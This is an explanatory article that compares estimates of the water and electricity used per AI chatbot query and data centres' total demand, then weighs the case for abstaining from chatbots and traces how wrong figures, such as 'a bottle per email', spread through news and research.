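The first widely quoted estimate, from Li and colleagues, was that GPT-3 uses 500 mL of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Their 2025 revision assumes a request of up to about 800 words and a reply of 150 to 300 words. It takes its energy figure, 4 Wh per request, from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which reported that generating 100 pages of text took about 0.4 kWh. With US averages for Microsoft's data centres, the estimate is 4 Wh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14), or 16.9 mL per request, of which only 2.2 mL is cooling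 water. That is about 30 requests per 500 mL. The range of 10 to 50 mostly reflects differences in data centre location, though readers could easily mistake it for a range of answer lengths.

Li and colleagues call the 4 Wh estimate conservative, citing a test in which a much smaller model used about 10 Wh per request. Oviedo and colleagues think such tests overstate commercial energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. So 4 Wh may have been fair for GPT-3 on 2020 hardware, but it is more than ten times the usual estimates for a text query in 2025.

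In September 2024 the Washington Post published a much larger figure, 519 mL for a single 100-word email written by GPT-4 (reported in Crouse 2024, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*). The Post made the estimate with Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, a co-author of the "Thirsty" paper. Both hauntsaninja and Masley give the Post's energy assumption as 0.14 kWh (140 Wh). That implies 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the sum of the "Thirsty" paper's two US factors without the PUE multiplier, so the 140 Wh probably already included the building's overhead.

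The French company Mistral AI reported in 2025 that a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, uses 45 mL of water. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* takes a life-cycle approach but excludes users' own devices. Willison, a software developer, reproduced a breakdown with seven stages, including building the data centre and making the servers, so the 45 mL should not be read as cooling water alone. With the US factors above, running the servers could account for the full 45 mL only if one reply took more than 10 Wh. Either Mistral's replies used far more electricity than other companies' did, or much of the water comes from manufacturing or an unusually water-intensive power supply.

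In a blog post quoted by Mytton, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about 0.32 mL. He didn't define either figure, but the water figure almost certainly covers only cooling at the data centre. Together, the two figures imply 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. Even in Texas, which has the lowest off-site water factor in Li and colleagues' table, generating 0.34 Wh would consume 0.44 mL, more than Altman's entire water figure.

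Google states that its 0.26 mL figure covers only cooling water. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it, rather than measuring each prompt's water use, by multiplying the median prompt's energy, less overhead, by the company's average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour for the previous year. They used an average to even out differences between seasons and sites. The figure is for water consumed. Google evaporates about 80 per cent of the water it withdraws, so withdrawal would be about 0.33 mL. In a footnote to the company's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) add that the results don't represent every Gemini text prompt.

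| Figure | Energy behind it | Litres per kWh | Water counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 519 mL per 100-word email | 140 Wh | 3.7 | On-site and off-site | Washington Post with Ren |
| 45 mL per 400-token reply | – | – | Life cycle, without users' devices | Mistral AI |
| 16.9 mL per medium GPT-3 request | 4 Wh | 4.2 | On-site and off-site, US average | Li and colleagues |
| 0.32 mL per average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 0.95 | Not stated, almost certainly on-site | Altman |
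| 0.26 mL per median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 1.1 | On-site | Elsworth and colleagues |

Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* attributes a more recent figure, about 29 mL per text prompt, to a United Nations University report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues' *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026). The same report uses 0.42 Wh per prompt, according to changingtimes' *UN University researchers urge action to combat the environmental impacts of AI*. If both figures describe the same prompt, each kilowatt-hour consumes 69 litres of water, about sixteen times the US average for data centres and power stations combined. The two figures probably describe different prompts or different kinds of water use, so 29 mL is not safe to quote for a chatbot message.

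### The bottle and the five drops

The Post's figure is about 2,000 times Google's, and the ratio splits into two parts:

- energy: 140 Wh ÷ 0.24 Wh = about 580
- water per unit of energy: 3.7 ÷ 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour = about 3.4

These factors multiply to roughly 2,000. Even if the Post and Google had agreed on every question about cooling and power stations, their figures would have differed almost 600-fold. The two tasks also differ, but a 100-word email is short, so a strict comparison would probably widen the gap.

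The argument over the bottle therefore depends on whether a short email ever took 140 Wh, and it almost certainly didn't. Masley notes that a server of the kind that ran GPT-4 draws about 10 kW, so one email would have to occupy the whole machine for 50 seconds to use 140 Wh, yet such servers answer many people at once. hauntsaninja reaches the same conclusion independently from prices. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one email would cost 0.84 cents, while OpenAI charged at most 0.12 cents for that much text from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was newer and cheaper than GPT-4, but hauntsaninja estimates that prices had fallen by a factor of six since GPT-4's launch. Six times as much would be at most 0.72 cents, still less than the electricity would cost.

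Masley, who has tried to reconstruct the 140 Wh figure, says Ren has not explained it. In a podcast interview, Ren described estimating GPT-4's energy use by scaling up from small open models, and said that writing two emails with it took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, which is about 137 Wh per email. Masley gets a similar number by estimating 5.1 Wh per email for a model with 70 billion parameters, based on a later paper by Ren's group, and multiplying by 26 because GPT-4 reportedly had 26 times as many parameters.

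If that is what happened, the scaling step was wrong. According to the same leak that put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, the model is a mixture of experts with about 280 billion parameters active for each token, so a multiplier of 4 would have been more reasonable than 26. Masley adds three more corrections, the largest of which is a factor of 4 to 20 from Oviedo and colleagues, and arrives at 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. The podcast remarks make the first half of this reconstruction convincing. The final range is much less convincing, because Masley multiplies corrections that may overlap, and none of them comes from measurements of GPT-4.

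Even with a pessimistic energy figure, one query would use far less than the claimed bottle of water. At de Vries's 2.9 Wh per request, the Post's figure of 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour would give about 11 mL, or roughly two teaspoons.

### Should Google have counted the power stations?

Ren was also among the first critics of Google's figure, telling The Verge, "They're just hiding the critical information" (quoted in PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*). The main complaint was that Google left out the water that power stations consume. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes the same exclusion. The issue was still in the news in November 2026, when Mukherjee wrote in TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that the five drops were "not the whole truth".

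At the 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour that Li and colleagues use, generating 0.24 Wh consumes 0.75 mL of water. Adding this missing water to Google's figure gives a total of about 1.0 mL. Li and colleagues also cite a higher US average from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour, which raises the total to 1.3 mL. PC Gamer cites the International Energy Agency as attributing 60 per cent of data centres' water consumption to indirect sources, and applying that share would make Google's total only 0.65 mL. Google runs data centres in many countries, so no US factor fits exactly, but a total of around 1 mL, or twenty drops, is reasonable.

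The critics are right that including off-site water makes Google's figure several times higher, but this makes almost no difference to the comparison with the bottle. With off-site water at 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, Google's total is 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the Post's 3.7. The Post's figure for water per query is still about 500 times larger, because its figure for energy per query is slightly more than 500 times larger.

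In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley replies to The Verge's report. Masley rounds Google's energy figure up to 0.3 Wh, applies a Berkeley Lab factor of 4.52 for the water used by power stations that supply data centres, and gets 1.62 mL per query. Masley argues that The Verge told readers Google was hiding water use but didn't say how much, although the amount is easy to calculate. Masley also argues that Google was open about what its water figure covers, because its paper defines the figure as water for cooling machines and data centre infrastructure.

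Both points are fair, but they don't fully answer the criticism. Elsworth and colleagues justify their boundary by what Google controls, yet they count the carbon dioxide from generating the electricity and leave out the water. It is hard to see why the two should be treated differently. Meta already reports the water used to generate its electricity, about 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023, so a large company can do it. The best argument for Google's choice is that the water used to cool data centres is usually drinkable and the water used by power stations mostly isn't, but that is a reason to publish a separate figure for each.

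Google's comparison with earlier work is harder to defend. Elsworth and colleagues call 0.26 mL "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 mL. The 45 mL figure is Mistral's and covers the full life cycle. The 50 mL figure is the top of Li and colleagues' range, which is for Washington State with its reservoirs, and it includes off-site water. Ren objects to the mismatch, and Masley, who otherwise takes Google's side, agrees that the company was somewhat deceptive here. A like-for-like comparison is 0.26 mL against 2.2 mL for cooling water, or about 1 mL against 16.9 mL for total water. Google's figure is lower by a factor of roughly 8 to 17, which is a large difference but smaller than the company claimed.

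Ren and de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) also object that Google compared its median with their averages. This could matter more than the water used at power stations, because Google's water figure, like the energy figure behind it, barely reflects long queries and leaves out images and video. At 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, a coding task would use about 55 mL of water if it took 13 Wh, the low estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues, and about 1.4 litres if it took 330 Wh, their high estimate. It is therefore plausible that some uses of AI take bottles of water, but not that a short email does.

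### Why an average says little about a dry county

In all these figures, a litre evaporated in a desert counts the same as one evaporated in a wet place. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each litre according to how scarce water is where it was taken. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites estimates that the US West and Southwest hold roughly 20 per cent of the country's servers but account for around 70 per cent of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint. By those estimates, the average server there has about nine times the weighted footprint of one elsewhere in the country.

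On-site and off-site water may also come from different river basins. Adding the two gives a sensible total for a query but doesn't show how much water is taken from any one river or reservoir. A county with little water needs the on-site figure for its own data centre. On-site water use at Microsoft's existing data centres ranges from 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour in Ireland to 1.63 in Arizona.

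Even a correct annual figure for the right county can mislead, because water systems have to meet demand on the hottest day. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) compares users by their peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average. Typical users of a public supply have a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, while data centres range from 3 to more than 30. Microsoft asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day at one site in Wisconsin where it expected to average 23,000. The site's use would look negligible if spread over a year of queries, but the town still needs pipes and pumps that can supply 700,000 gallons in a day. For this reason, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* recommends that companies report their peak use as well as their annual total.

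A data centre's total water use can be far larger than people would guess from five drops per query. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, reports that Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024. That would cover about 19 trillion prompts at 0.26 mL each, or more than 50 billion a day. The comparison is artificial because the site does many other kinds of computing, but it shows that residents can't work out local demand from a per-query figure.

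Google's average overstates on-site water use in some dry places. Elsworth and colleagues say that Google's new data centres in areas of high water stress will normally use air cooling, and they expect on-site use there to approach zero as older sites close. Until then, some people in dry areas may live near an older, evaporatively cooled site that uses well above the average behind Google's five-drop estimate.

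## One user's share and the total

Fifty short text prompts a day would use about 5.7 kWh of electricity a year, at the 0.31 Wh per prompt that Oviedo and colleagues estimate. Fifty long reasoning queries a day, at 3.91 Wh each, would use about 71 kWh. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, says a typical US home uses about 30 kWh a day, or roughly 11,000 kWh a year. The short prompts would add 0.05 per cent to that and the long ones 0.65 per cent. In a home that uses a quarter as much electricity, they would add 0.2 and 2.6 per cent.

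Coding agents can noticeably raise one user's electricity use. Vartziotis and colleagues analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work, which used either 10 or 250 kWh, depending on which energy model is right. A full year at that pace would take about 50 or 1,300 kWh, and the higher figure is 12 per cent of a US home's annual electricity use.

Masley also estimates that each prompt emits 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide, including training and hardware. At that rate, 50 prompts a day would add about 0.03 per cent to an average American's emissions. Masley has since become a little less confident. *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) estimates that 200 to 1,000 prompts would raise a person's footprint by 1 per cent, so 50 would add between 0.05 and 0.25 per cent.

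### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that serving a billion ordinary queries a day takes about 0.7 GWh, or 0.26 TWh a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). According to International Energy Agency (IEA) findings reproduced by NS Energy, all the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, which is about 1,600 times as much.

Even billions of queries a day account for only a small share of the electricity data centres use. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion a day by July 2025, which implies about 0.7 TWh a year, or 1.6 TWh if one query in ten is long. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that 10 billion a day, roughly the volume of web search, would use 1.2 TWh a year. That figure assumes future efficiency gains, and without them it would be about 2.7 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* similarly estimates that if simple AI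 text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use.

A query can use almost no electricity even though AI's total demand is very large, because short text queries make up very little of that demand. Kauf (2026) illustrates this in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, by noting that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

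### What uses the rest

Until recently, most of data centres' electricity went to ordinary computing. *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?* (Gilbert, 2025) attributes only 14 per cent of their energy use to AI, and far more to apps, databases, email, video streaming and cloud storage. Masley uses 15 per cent. Either share of the 2024 total is about 60 TWh, still more than 200 times the electricity for a billion queries a day.

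Masley estimates that training takes roughly 40 per cent of the energy that AI models use in the US. By his figures, a single training run for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 310 GWh, more than the roughly 260 GWh needed to answer a billion short queries a day for a year. Divided among Grok's 30 million monthly users, that is about 10 kWh each, nearly twice what the person with 50 short prompts a day uses in a year.

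Masley's post underestimates the energy used for training in one place. It adds 40 per cent to 0.3 Wh to get roughly 0.4 Wh per prompt, but if training takes 40 per cent of the total, then 0.3 Wh is the other 60 per cent and the total is 0.5 Wh. In a log of corrections, Masley also raised the training energy for GPT-4 from 0.3 to 1 Wh per prompt, after concluding that people had used the model far less than first assumed. One person's chatbot use remains small after either change, but the second roughly doubles the energy per prompt, from about 0.6 to 1.3 Wh, including 0.3 Wh for the answer itself.

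Agents, reasoning and video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, according to the IEA. If coding tasks use 13 or 330 Wh each, as Vartziotis and colleagues calculated, a billion a day would use about 5 or 120 TWh a year. It's unclear how close the world is to that number, because there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI.

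Some AI also runs without a user asking for it. Gilbert thinks that individuals' use of language models may be as little as 3 per cent of all AI use, and that most of the rest comes from systems organisations run to recommend products, target advertisements and make decisions. Joshi, in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, suspects, without data, that a big part of text generation happens without any clear human intent, as with the AI summaries in Google's search results. Even if so, unrequested text can't account for much of the gap, since the IEA's 4 TWh would cover an AI answer to every web search in the world. Recommendation and advertising systems might account for much more of it.

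### How much of each forecast is AI

The IEA's 2026 update estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects use by AI-focused data centres to triple over that period, and Kauf's slides show use by conventional ones growing by 40 per cent. For all four figures to hold, AI-focused centres must have used about 170 TWh in 2025, about a third of the total, and would use about 510 TWh in 2030, slightly more than half.

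A third is well above Gilbert's 14 per cent, and a year's growth explains only part of the difference. AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, so they would already have used about 27 per cent of the total in 2024. The rest of the difference probably comes from different definitions, because the figure for AI-focused centres includes any other work done in them, while Gilbert's covers only AI work.

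The United Nations University report of June 2026 needs the most careful reading. For 2025 it gives 448 TWh and 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and AP's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres rival most countries* (2026) correctly describes these as figures for all data centres. For 2030, the press release in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) gives 945 TWh for "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". In the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025), that number is the base case for all data centres. The release could therefore lead readers to attribute the electricity used for email and video streaming to AI. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University made this objection in the Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*, but accepted that AI is sharply increasing demand in some areas.

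Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh of electricity in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. AI used about 40 TWh of the 2023 total, a little under a quarter. The laboratory expected AI servers to account for about half of the total in 2028.

| Total for all data centres | Year | AI's part | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
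| 415 TWh, world | 2024 | About 15 per cent (AI work) or 27 per cent (AI-focused centres) | NS Energy |
| 485 TWh, world | 2025 | About a third | IEA |
| 448 TWh, world | 2025 | About a third, if the IEA's split applies | AP |
| 325 to 580 TWh, US | 2028 | About half | Lawrence Berkeley |
| 945 TWh, world | 2030 | About half, if the IEA's split applies | UNRIC |
| 950 TWh, world | 2030 | Slightly more than half | IEA |

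Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's electricity use before. Oviedo and colleagues recall a 1999 warning that the internet could take half of the US grid's electricity by 2010, but the actual share peaked at around 2 per cent. A 2015 projection had data centres using 8,000 TWh worldwide by 2030. Oviedo and colleagues now cite 600 to 800 TWh for that year, less than the IEA expects.

### The argument for giving up chatbots

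Some people conclude from totals like these that they should stop using AI. Written out, their argument has four premises:

1. AI's total environmental harm is serious.
2. My use adds to it.
3. Small contributions to a serious harm count morally.
4. Abstaining reduces the total.

Masley rejects the conclusion outright, and Gilbert sees "little sense" in discouraging personal use for environmental reasons. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, Willison (2025) reports that Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, stopped worrying about individual use after looking at the numbers. Joshi, by contrast, boycotts generative AI and encourages others to do the same.

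### Is the total harm serious?

AI's share of world emissions is still small. Masley gives two figures for 2024 in the same post, 30 and 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.07 and 0.11 per cent of the world total. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2 per cent of the world electricity sector's emissions that year.

Joshi thinks small percentages hide the problem. Google's energy use was already rising, and Joshi calculates that its rate of growth doubled between 2023 and 2024. In the US, new renewable power that could have displaced coal and gas is supplying data centres instead. Joshi has also asked at what percentage data centres would count as a problem, and complains of never getting an answer.

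Masley offers a rough test rather than a percentage. By this test, an activity is bad for the environment if the world couldn't avoid the worst of climate change with everyone doing it while the grid is still becoming clean. Chatting with AI easily passes, but it's less obvious that a whole industry does if its electricity use triples in five years.

Masley also argues that AI will probably prevent more emissions than it causes, citing an IEA scenario in which existing AI applications cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. The IEA's wording is more cautious. It describes potential reductions, "if realized", under widespread adoption, and its 2026 update lists missing skills and poor data as barriers. The savings would come from uses such as running factories and grids better, so they can't be credited to a person's everyday chatbot use.

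AI's environmental cost is large enough to need public policy, but AI is not currently one of the main causes of climate change.

### Does one person's use add to it?

One might object that another query adds nothing because capacity is fixed, the servers are running anyway, and the model is already trained.

One more query adds to total energy use, but probably by less than the published averages suggest. In a test by Luo and colleagues, a server drew 190 watts more when its output rose by about 1,090 tokens per second. Each extra token therefore took about 0.17 joules, while the average at the higher load was 0.92 joules. If commercial servers behave similarly, one more query on a busy machine uses about a fifth of the average energy per query in the short run.

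Over a longer period, companies build capacity for the demand they expect. Suppose a company buys another server whenever daily traffic grows by 100,000 queries. Most people who send 50 a day won't trigger a purchase, but each has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so. On average, each person is responsible for a two-thousandth of a server, the same share they would get if the server were divided equally among the 100,000 queries. The published averages are therefore a reasonable guide to the long-run effect, provided that purchases follow use.

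The IEA says that the pace of data center construction is sensitive to what investors expect to earn, and that major AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Someone who cancels a $20 monthly subscription reduces the company's revenue by $240 a year, while the electricity for 50 short prompts a day costs about $1 a year at the price Masley pays in Washington, DC. A paying user could therefore have more influence on construction than their share of the electricity suggests, though how much more is unknown. A free user who quits may save the company money.

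In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley replies to this kind of argument that everything else depends on a large infrastructure too. If the climate impact of a prompt includes the AI build-out, then the impact of nine seconds of television should include the television industry, and Masley suspects that the two roughly cancel out. This answers people who count infrastructure only for AI. It doesn't answer the point about demand, because AI capacity is growing fast and an extra AI user is more likely than an extra television viewer to cause new construction.

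### Do small contributions count?

Masley argues in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that a tiny share of one person's emissions is still a tiny share when everyone makes the same cut. If a million people each cut their emissions by 0.03 per cent, their combined emissions fall by 0.03 per cent. The arithmetic is right, and it's a good answer to anyone who thinks small savings become big ones when many people make them.

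Masley then tries to confirm the argument by comparing one heavy user with the world, but makes a mistake. He writes in the cheat sheet that 100 prompts add 0.007 per cent to an American's daily emissions, and explains why AI's share of world emissions is ten times higher. However, 100 prompts at 0.28 grams each come to 28 grams, which the same post elsewhere equates with 0.07 per cent, so the tenfold gap doesn't exist. The gap is real for a more typical user. Masley's figures of 400 million people and a billion daily prompts imply two or three prompts each, or about 0.002 per cent of daily emissions. AI's share of world emissions is about forty times that, largely because most AI isn't chat. The argument therefore shows that chatbots are a small source of emissions, but not whether AI as a whole is.

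If emissions do harm in proportion to their size, then the 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide from a year of 50 prompts a day do a little harm, and the user has a weak reason to avoid them. In line with this, *The false dichotomy of systemic and individual behaviour change*, an article in Ritchie's newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, says that individual actions matter, especially when many people take them. A person can believe that and still think chatbots' emissions are too small to worry about.

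Other personal choices can help the climate more than giving up chatbots. Masley estimates that skipping one flight to Europe saves as much as skipping 10 million prompts, which would take the same user nearly 550 years to send. Gilbert would rather people insulated their homes. Belshaw, in *Oh I’m using more energy. I should really try to reduce it*, calls Masley's comparisons whataboutism, and someone could skip both the flight and the chatbot. Masley replies that public attention to climate change is scarce and that advice about prompts crowds out better advice. But Joshi, who works in the climate movement, has not found a single organisation or prominent environmentalist scolding people for using ChatGPT, which weakens Masley's reply. Ritchie's sense is that many climate-conscious people feel guilty anyway.

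Joshi's better objection to the comparisons is that a chatbot often replaces something far more efficient. Someone who uses one for arithmetic should compare it with a calculator, not an oven. Masley compares it with other ways of spending the time and concludes that an hour of reading AI answers can lower a person's emissions, because it replaces driving or gaming. Both are right about some uses, but using a chatbot at work, on a laptop that would have been on anyway, doesn't replace driving or gaming.

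### Does abstaining lower the total?

At present, one user's abstaining from AI may not reduce total electricity use. The IEA reports shortages of chips, memory and grid connections, and expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. When supply limits how much computing power companies can sell, another customer can use whatever one user gives up. Abstaining would then reduce electricity use only later, by leading companies to expect less demand and build less.

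Oviedo and colleagues describe a 30-megawatt data centre that uses a little under 0.6 GWh a day, enough for about 800 million ordinary queries. About 16 million people who each send 50 queries a day would have to quit to make it unnecessary, or more than 300 million people who send two or three. The largest AI data centres now under construction are many times the size of this one.

Total energy use can rise even as each query uses less. If the energy per query halves and people send three times as many queries, the total rises by half. Any extra use caused by the saving itself, for instance because cheaper answers attract more customers, is called the rebound effect. When this extra use exceeds the saving, economists call it Jevons' paradox. Turnbull-McRae (2026), in *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world’s electricity*, notes that people often try to calm concern about data centres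 by saying that AI models will need less energy as they improve. Oviedo and colleagues expect efficiency gains of 8 to 20 times from methods already in sight, but warn that lower energy per query can lead to more queries and longer answers.

Recent data support the warning. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centres still used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold figure applied to all their work, they did about 15 times as much of it. Efficiency alone hasn't reduced the total, though not all of the growth is rebound, because better models would have attracted users even at the old efficiency. Rebound is discouraging for someone thinking of writing shorter prompts, since others can use the computing they free up, but it supports the case for limiting the industry's total electricity use.

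Joshi accepts that a boycott won't save much carbon dioxide and defends it as a political act, a refusal to improve the usage figures of an industry that behaves badly. Wagner makes this defence more generally in *How individual actions can combat climate change*. Wagner argues that vegetarians won't cut emissions at scale by giving up beef, but they form a committed group that pushes for wider climate policies. There is also evidence that people who agree to one step more readily agree to the next, although Wagner acknowledges that people can also feel a single action is enough.

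People who stopped using chatbots to save electricity have good reason to reconsider if they learn that a query takes 0.3 Wh rather than 3 Wh, but the lower figure doesn't affect Joshi's reasons for a boycott. People can also campaign for change without giving up chatbots. Belshaw wants governments to regulate technology companies to protect the environment, and doubts that blaming users is the best strategy.

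## How the figures spread through the media

In 2024 an international agency, an investment bank and an electricity research institute each published a figure of about 3 Wh per chatbot query, and news organisations quoted all three. Their figures match a single estimate from 2023, which de Vries had given as a maximum. The best-known claims about water have similar histories.

### Ten times a Google search

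The claim that a chatbot query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search began as a remark about money. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. The full Reuters story, which Inquirer Business (2023) republished as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*, is about Alphabet's profits. It cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a search costs a fifth of a cent. Ten times that is 2 cents, which fits Altman's statement that a ChatGPT conversation cost a couple of cents or more. Hennessy expected the cost to fall quickly and called it "a couple year problem at worst".

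Eight months later de Vries used the remark to estimate electricity use, multiplying the 0.3 Wh per search given in a 2009 Google blog post by ten to get 3 Wh per chatbot reply. But this works only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a search and of a chatbot reply, which there is little reason to expect. Reuters attributed the extra expense mainly to billions of dollars' worth of chips. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3 Wh costs about 0.02 cents, or 1 per cent of the cost of a 2-cent reply.

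De Vries also reached the number a second way, through the estimate of ChatGPT's servers that gave "at most, 2.9 Wh per request". The same commentary lists 3.96 Wh for BLOOM, an open research model, and 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for a version of Google that used AI in every search. It ends with a warning against both very optimistic and very pessimistic expectations.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace the 3 Wh figure to Hennessy alone. They object that he was speaking second-hand, since he had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing. They leave out the server estimate, and the agencies that spread the figure wrote 2.9, not 3. Their criticism of the "ten times" ratio is stronger, because the ratio depends on a search figure that was already 14 years old in 2023, from a time when Google's search engine worked quite differently.

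The IEA gave the numbers much more authority in January 2024. According to S&P Global (2024), the agency's *Electricity 2024* report put a typical Google search at 0.3 Wh and a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh, without the words "at most". The IEA added that, with 9 billion searches a day, this would require almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. All three inputs appear in de Vries's commentary. The calculation contains a small error. At 2.9 Wh each, 9 billion requests a day would use 9.5 TWh a year in total, which is 8.5 TWh more than ordinary searches would use.

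In May 2024, Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024) opened by stating the ratio as fact for the average ChatGPT query and credited the 2.9 Wh figure to the IEA. The German news agency dpa repeated the ratio in June, in an article The Star ran as *Power grab* (2024). The article credits the ratio to Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, and adds that the institute's projections echo the IEA's. A reader could reasonably have taken these for three independent sources. Gizmodo Australia described both numbers as the IEA's estimates.

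Specialists have since revised the figure downward. Epoch AI called 3 Wh a likely overestimate in February 2025. Online Journalism Blog's *How to reduce the environmental impact of using AI*, a guide for reporters, warned that early, widely cited estimates were too high. The IEA's latest estimate for answering every search with AI is less than half its 2024 figure.

The new figure for a chatbot, 0.3 Wh, is the same as the old figure for a search. But comparing them is no better than the original comparison, because one figure is for a 2025 chatbot and the other is for a 2009 search engine, and the current ratio is unknown.

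### A bottle of water per email

The Washington Post's figure of one bottle of water per 100-word email was a new calculation for GPT-4, not a misreading of Li and colleagues' estimate of one bottle per 10 to 50 GPT-3 responses. The Post's calculation assumed far higher energy use. Writers later merged the two figures, probably because both are expressed in bottles of water.

Marketplace's *A simple AI query uses a bottle of water* (2026), a US public radio story from October, credits researchers at the University of California, Riverside, with calculating that generating a 100-word email takes about a bottle of fresh water. But the story links to the 2023 paper, which gives a figure of one bottle per 10 to 50 responses.

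The headline also extends the claim from an email to any simple query and attributes the whole bottle to cooling the servers. Most of the water in the Post's estimate was probably for generating electricity. With the US averages that Li and colleagues use, cooling would account for about 77 of the 519 mL. The full story is more accurate than the headline because it explains that power plants use water too.

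The same outlet can also publish both versions. On 18 June 2026, the headline of Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) gave roughly a bottle of water for one email. Thirteen days later, the headline of its *AI feels weightless, but it's thirsty* (2026) gave a bottle for 10 to 50 replies. Each headline is a fair account of its source. The June one states that the figure includes electricity generation, and the July one mentions that estimates vary widely by location. But a regular reader could not easily tell that the difference comes from the model and the energy assumption rather than from anything special about emails. Also that June, Fadilpasic's *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (2026), on the technology site BGR, gave the email version and attributed the consumption to cooling.

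Researchers make the same mistake. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), presented at CHI, a major conference on how people interact with computers, puts the water use of a single medium-length GPT-3 response at half a litre. It cites Li and colleagues, who gave that figure for 10 to 50 responses. Their US average is 16.9 mL per response, so the claim is about 30 times too high.

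The mistake does not affect the paper's experiment, which tests how people respond to energy labels. It appears in the introduction, where authors explain why a topic matters and often take numbers from elsewhere without checking them closely. The harm is mostly to later work, because other researchers can now cite a 2026 conference paper for the half-litre figure without opening the original source.

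### A thousand times a district's water

Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* (2025), a widely read book about OpenAI and its industry, that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's entire population. Masley challenged the comparison in late 2025. Hao traced the error to the local water authority and published a correction. The authority had labelled its figure for residents' consumption as litres when it should have been cubic metres.

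A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the mistake made the residents' consumption look a thousand times too small. With the correct figure, the data centre could use roughly as much water as all the residents together. That would still be a very large demand from one customer, and it would have supported Hao's point about local water nearly as well.

A rough check could have caught the error. Cerrillos has more than 80,000 residents, so a thousand times their consumption is what more than 80 million people would use, and Chile has about 20 million.

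### What changes along the way

Unit errors like this one tend to be enormous, because related units often differ by a factor of a thousand, and their size makes them the easiest to catch. De Vries's step from dollars to watt-hours was harder to spot because the result looked plausible and a second estimate agreed with it. Klesel and Messer make a milder unit error when they give the energy for generating an image as about 0.5 W, which was almost certainly meant to be watt-hours.

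An older claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, was wrong. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2019 study led by Emma Strubell, who also co-wrote their paper. Strubell's team estimated emissions of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for neural architecture search, an automated search for the best model design that requires a lot of computing. A tweet containing the estimate spread widely, and MIT Technology Review (in an article by Hao) and Forbes reported it.

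People then took the five-car figure to be the emissions from training any model. The smallest training job in the same study emitted about 12 kilograms, so the figure is more than 20,000 times too high for that job. Klesel and Messer repeat a version of this claim, writing that the emissions from training "a single model" could rival those of several cars.

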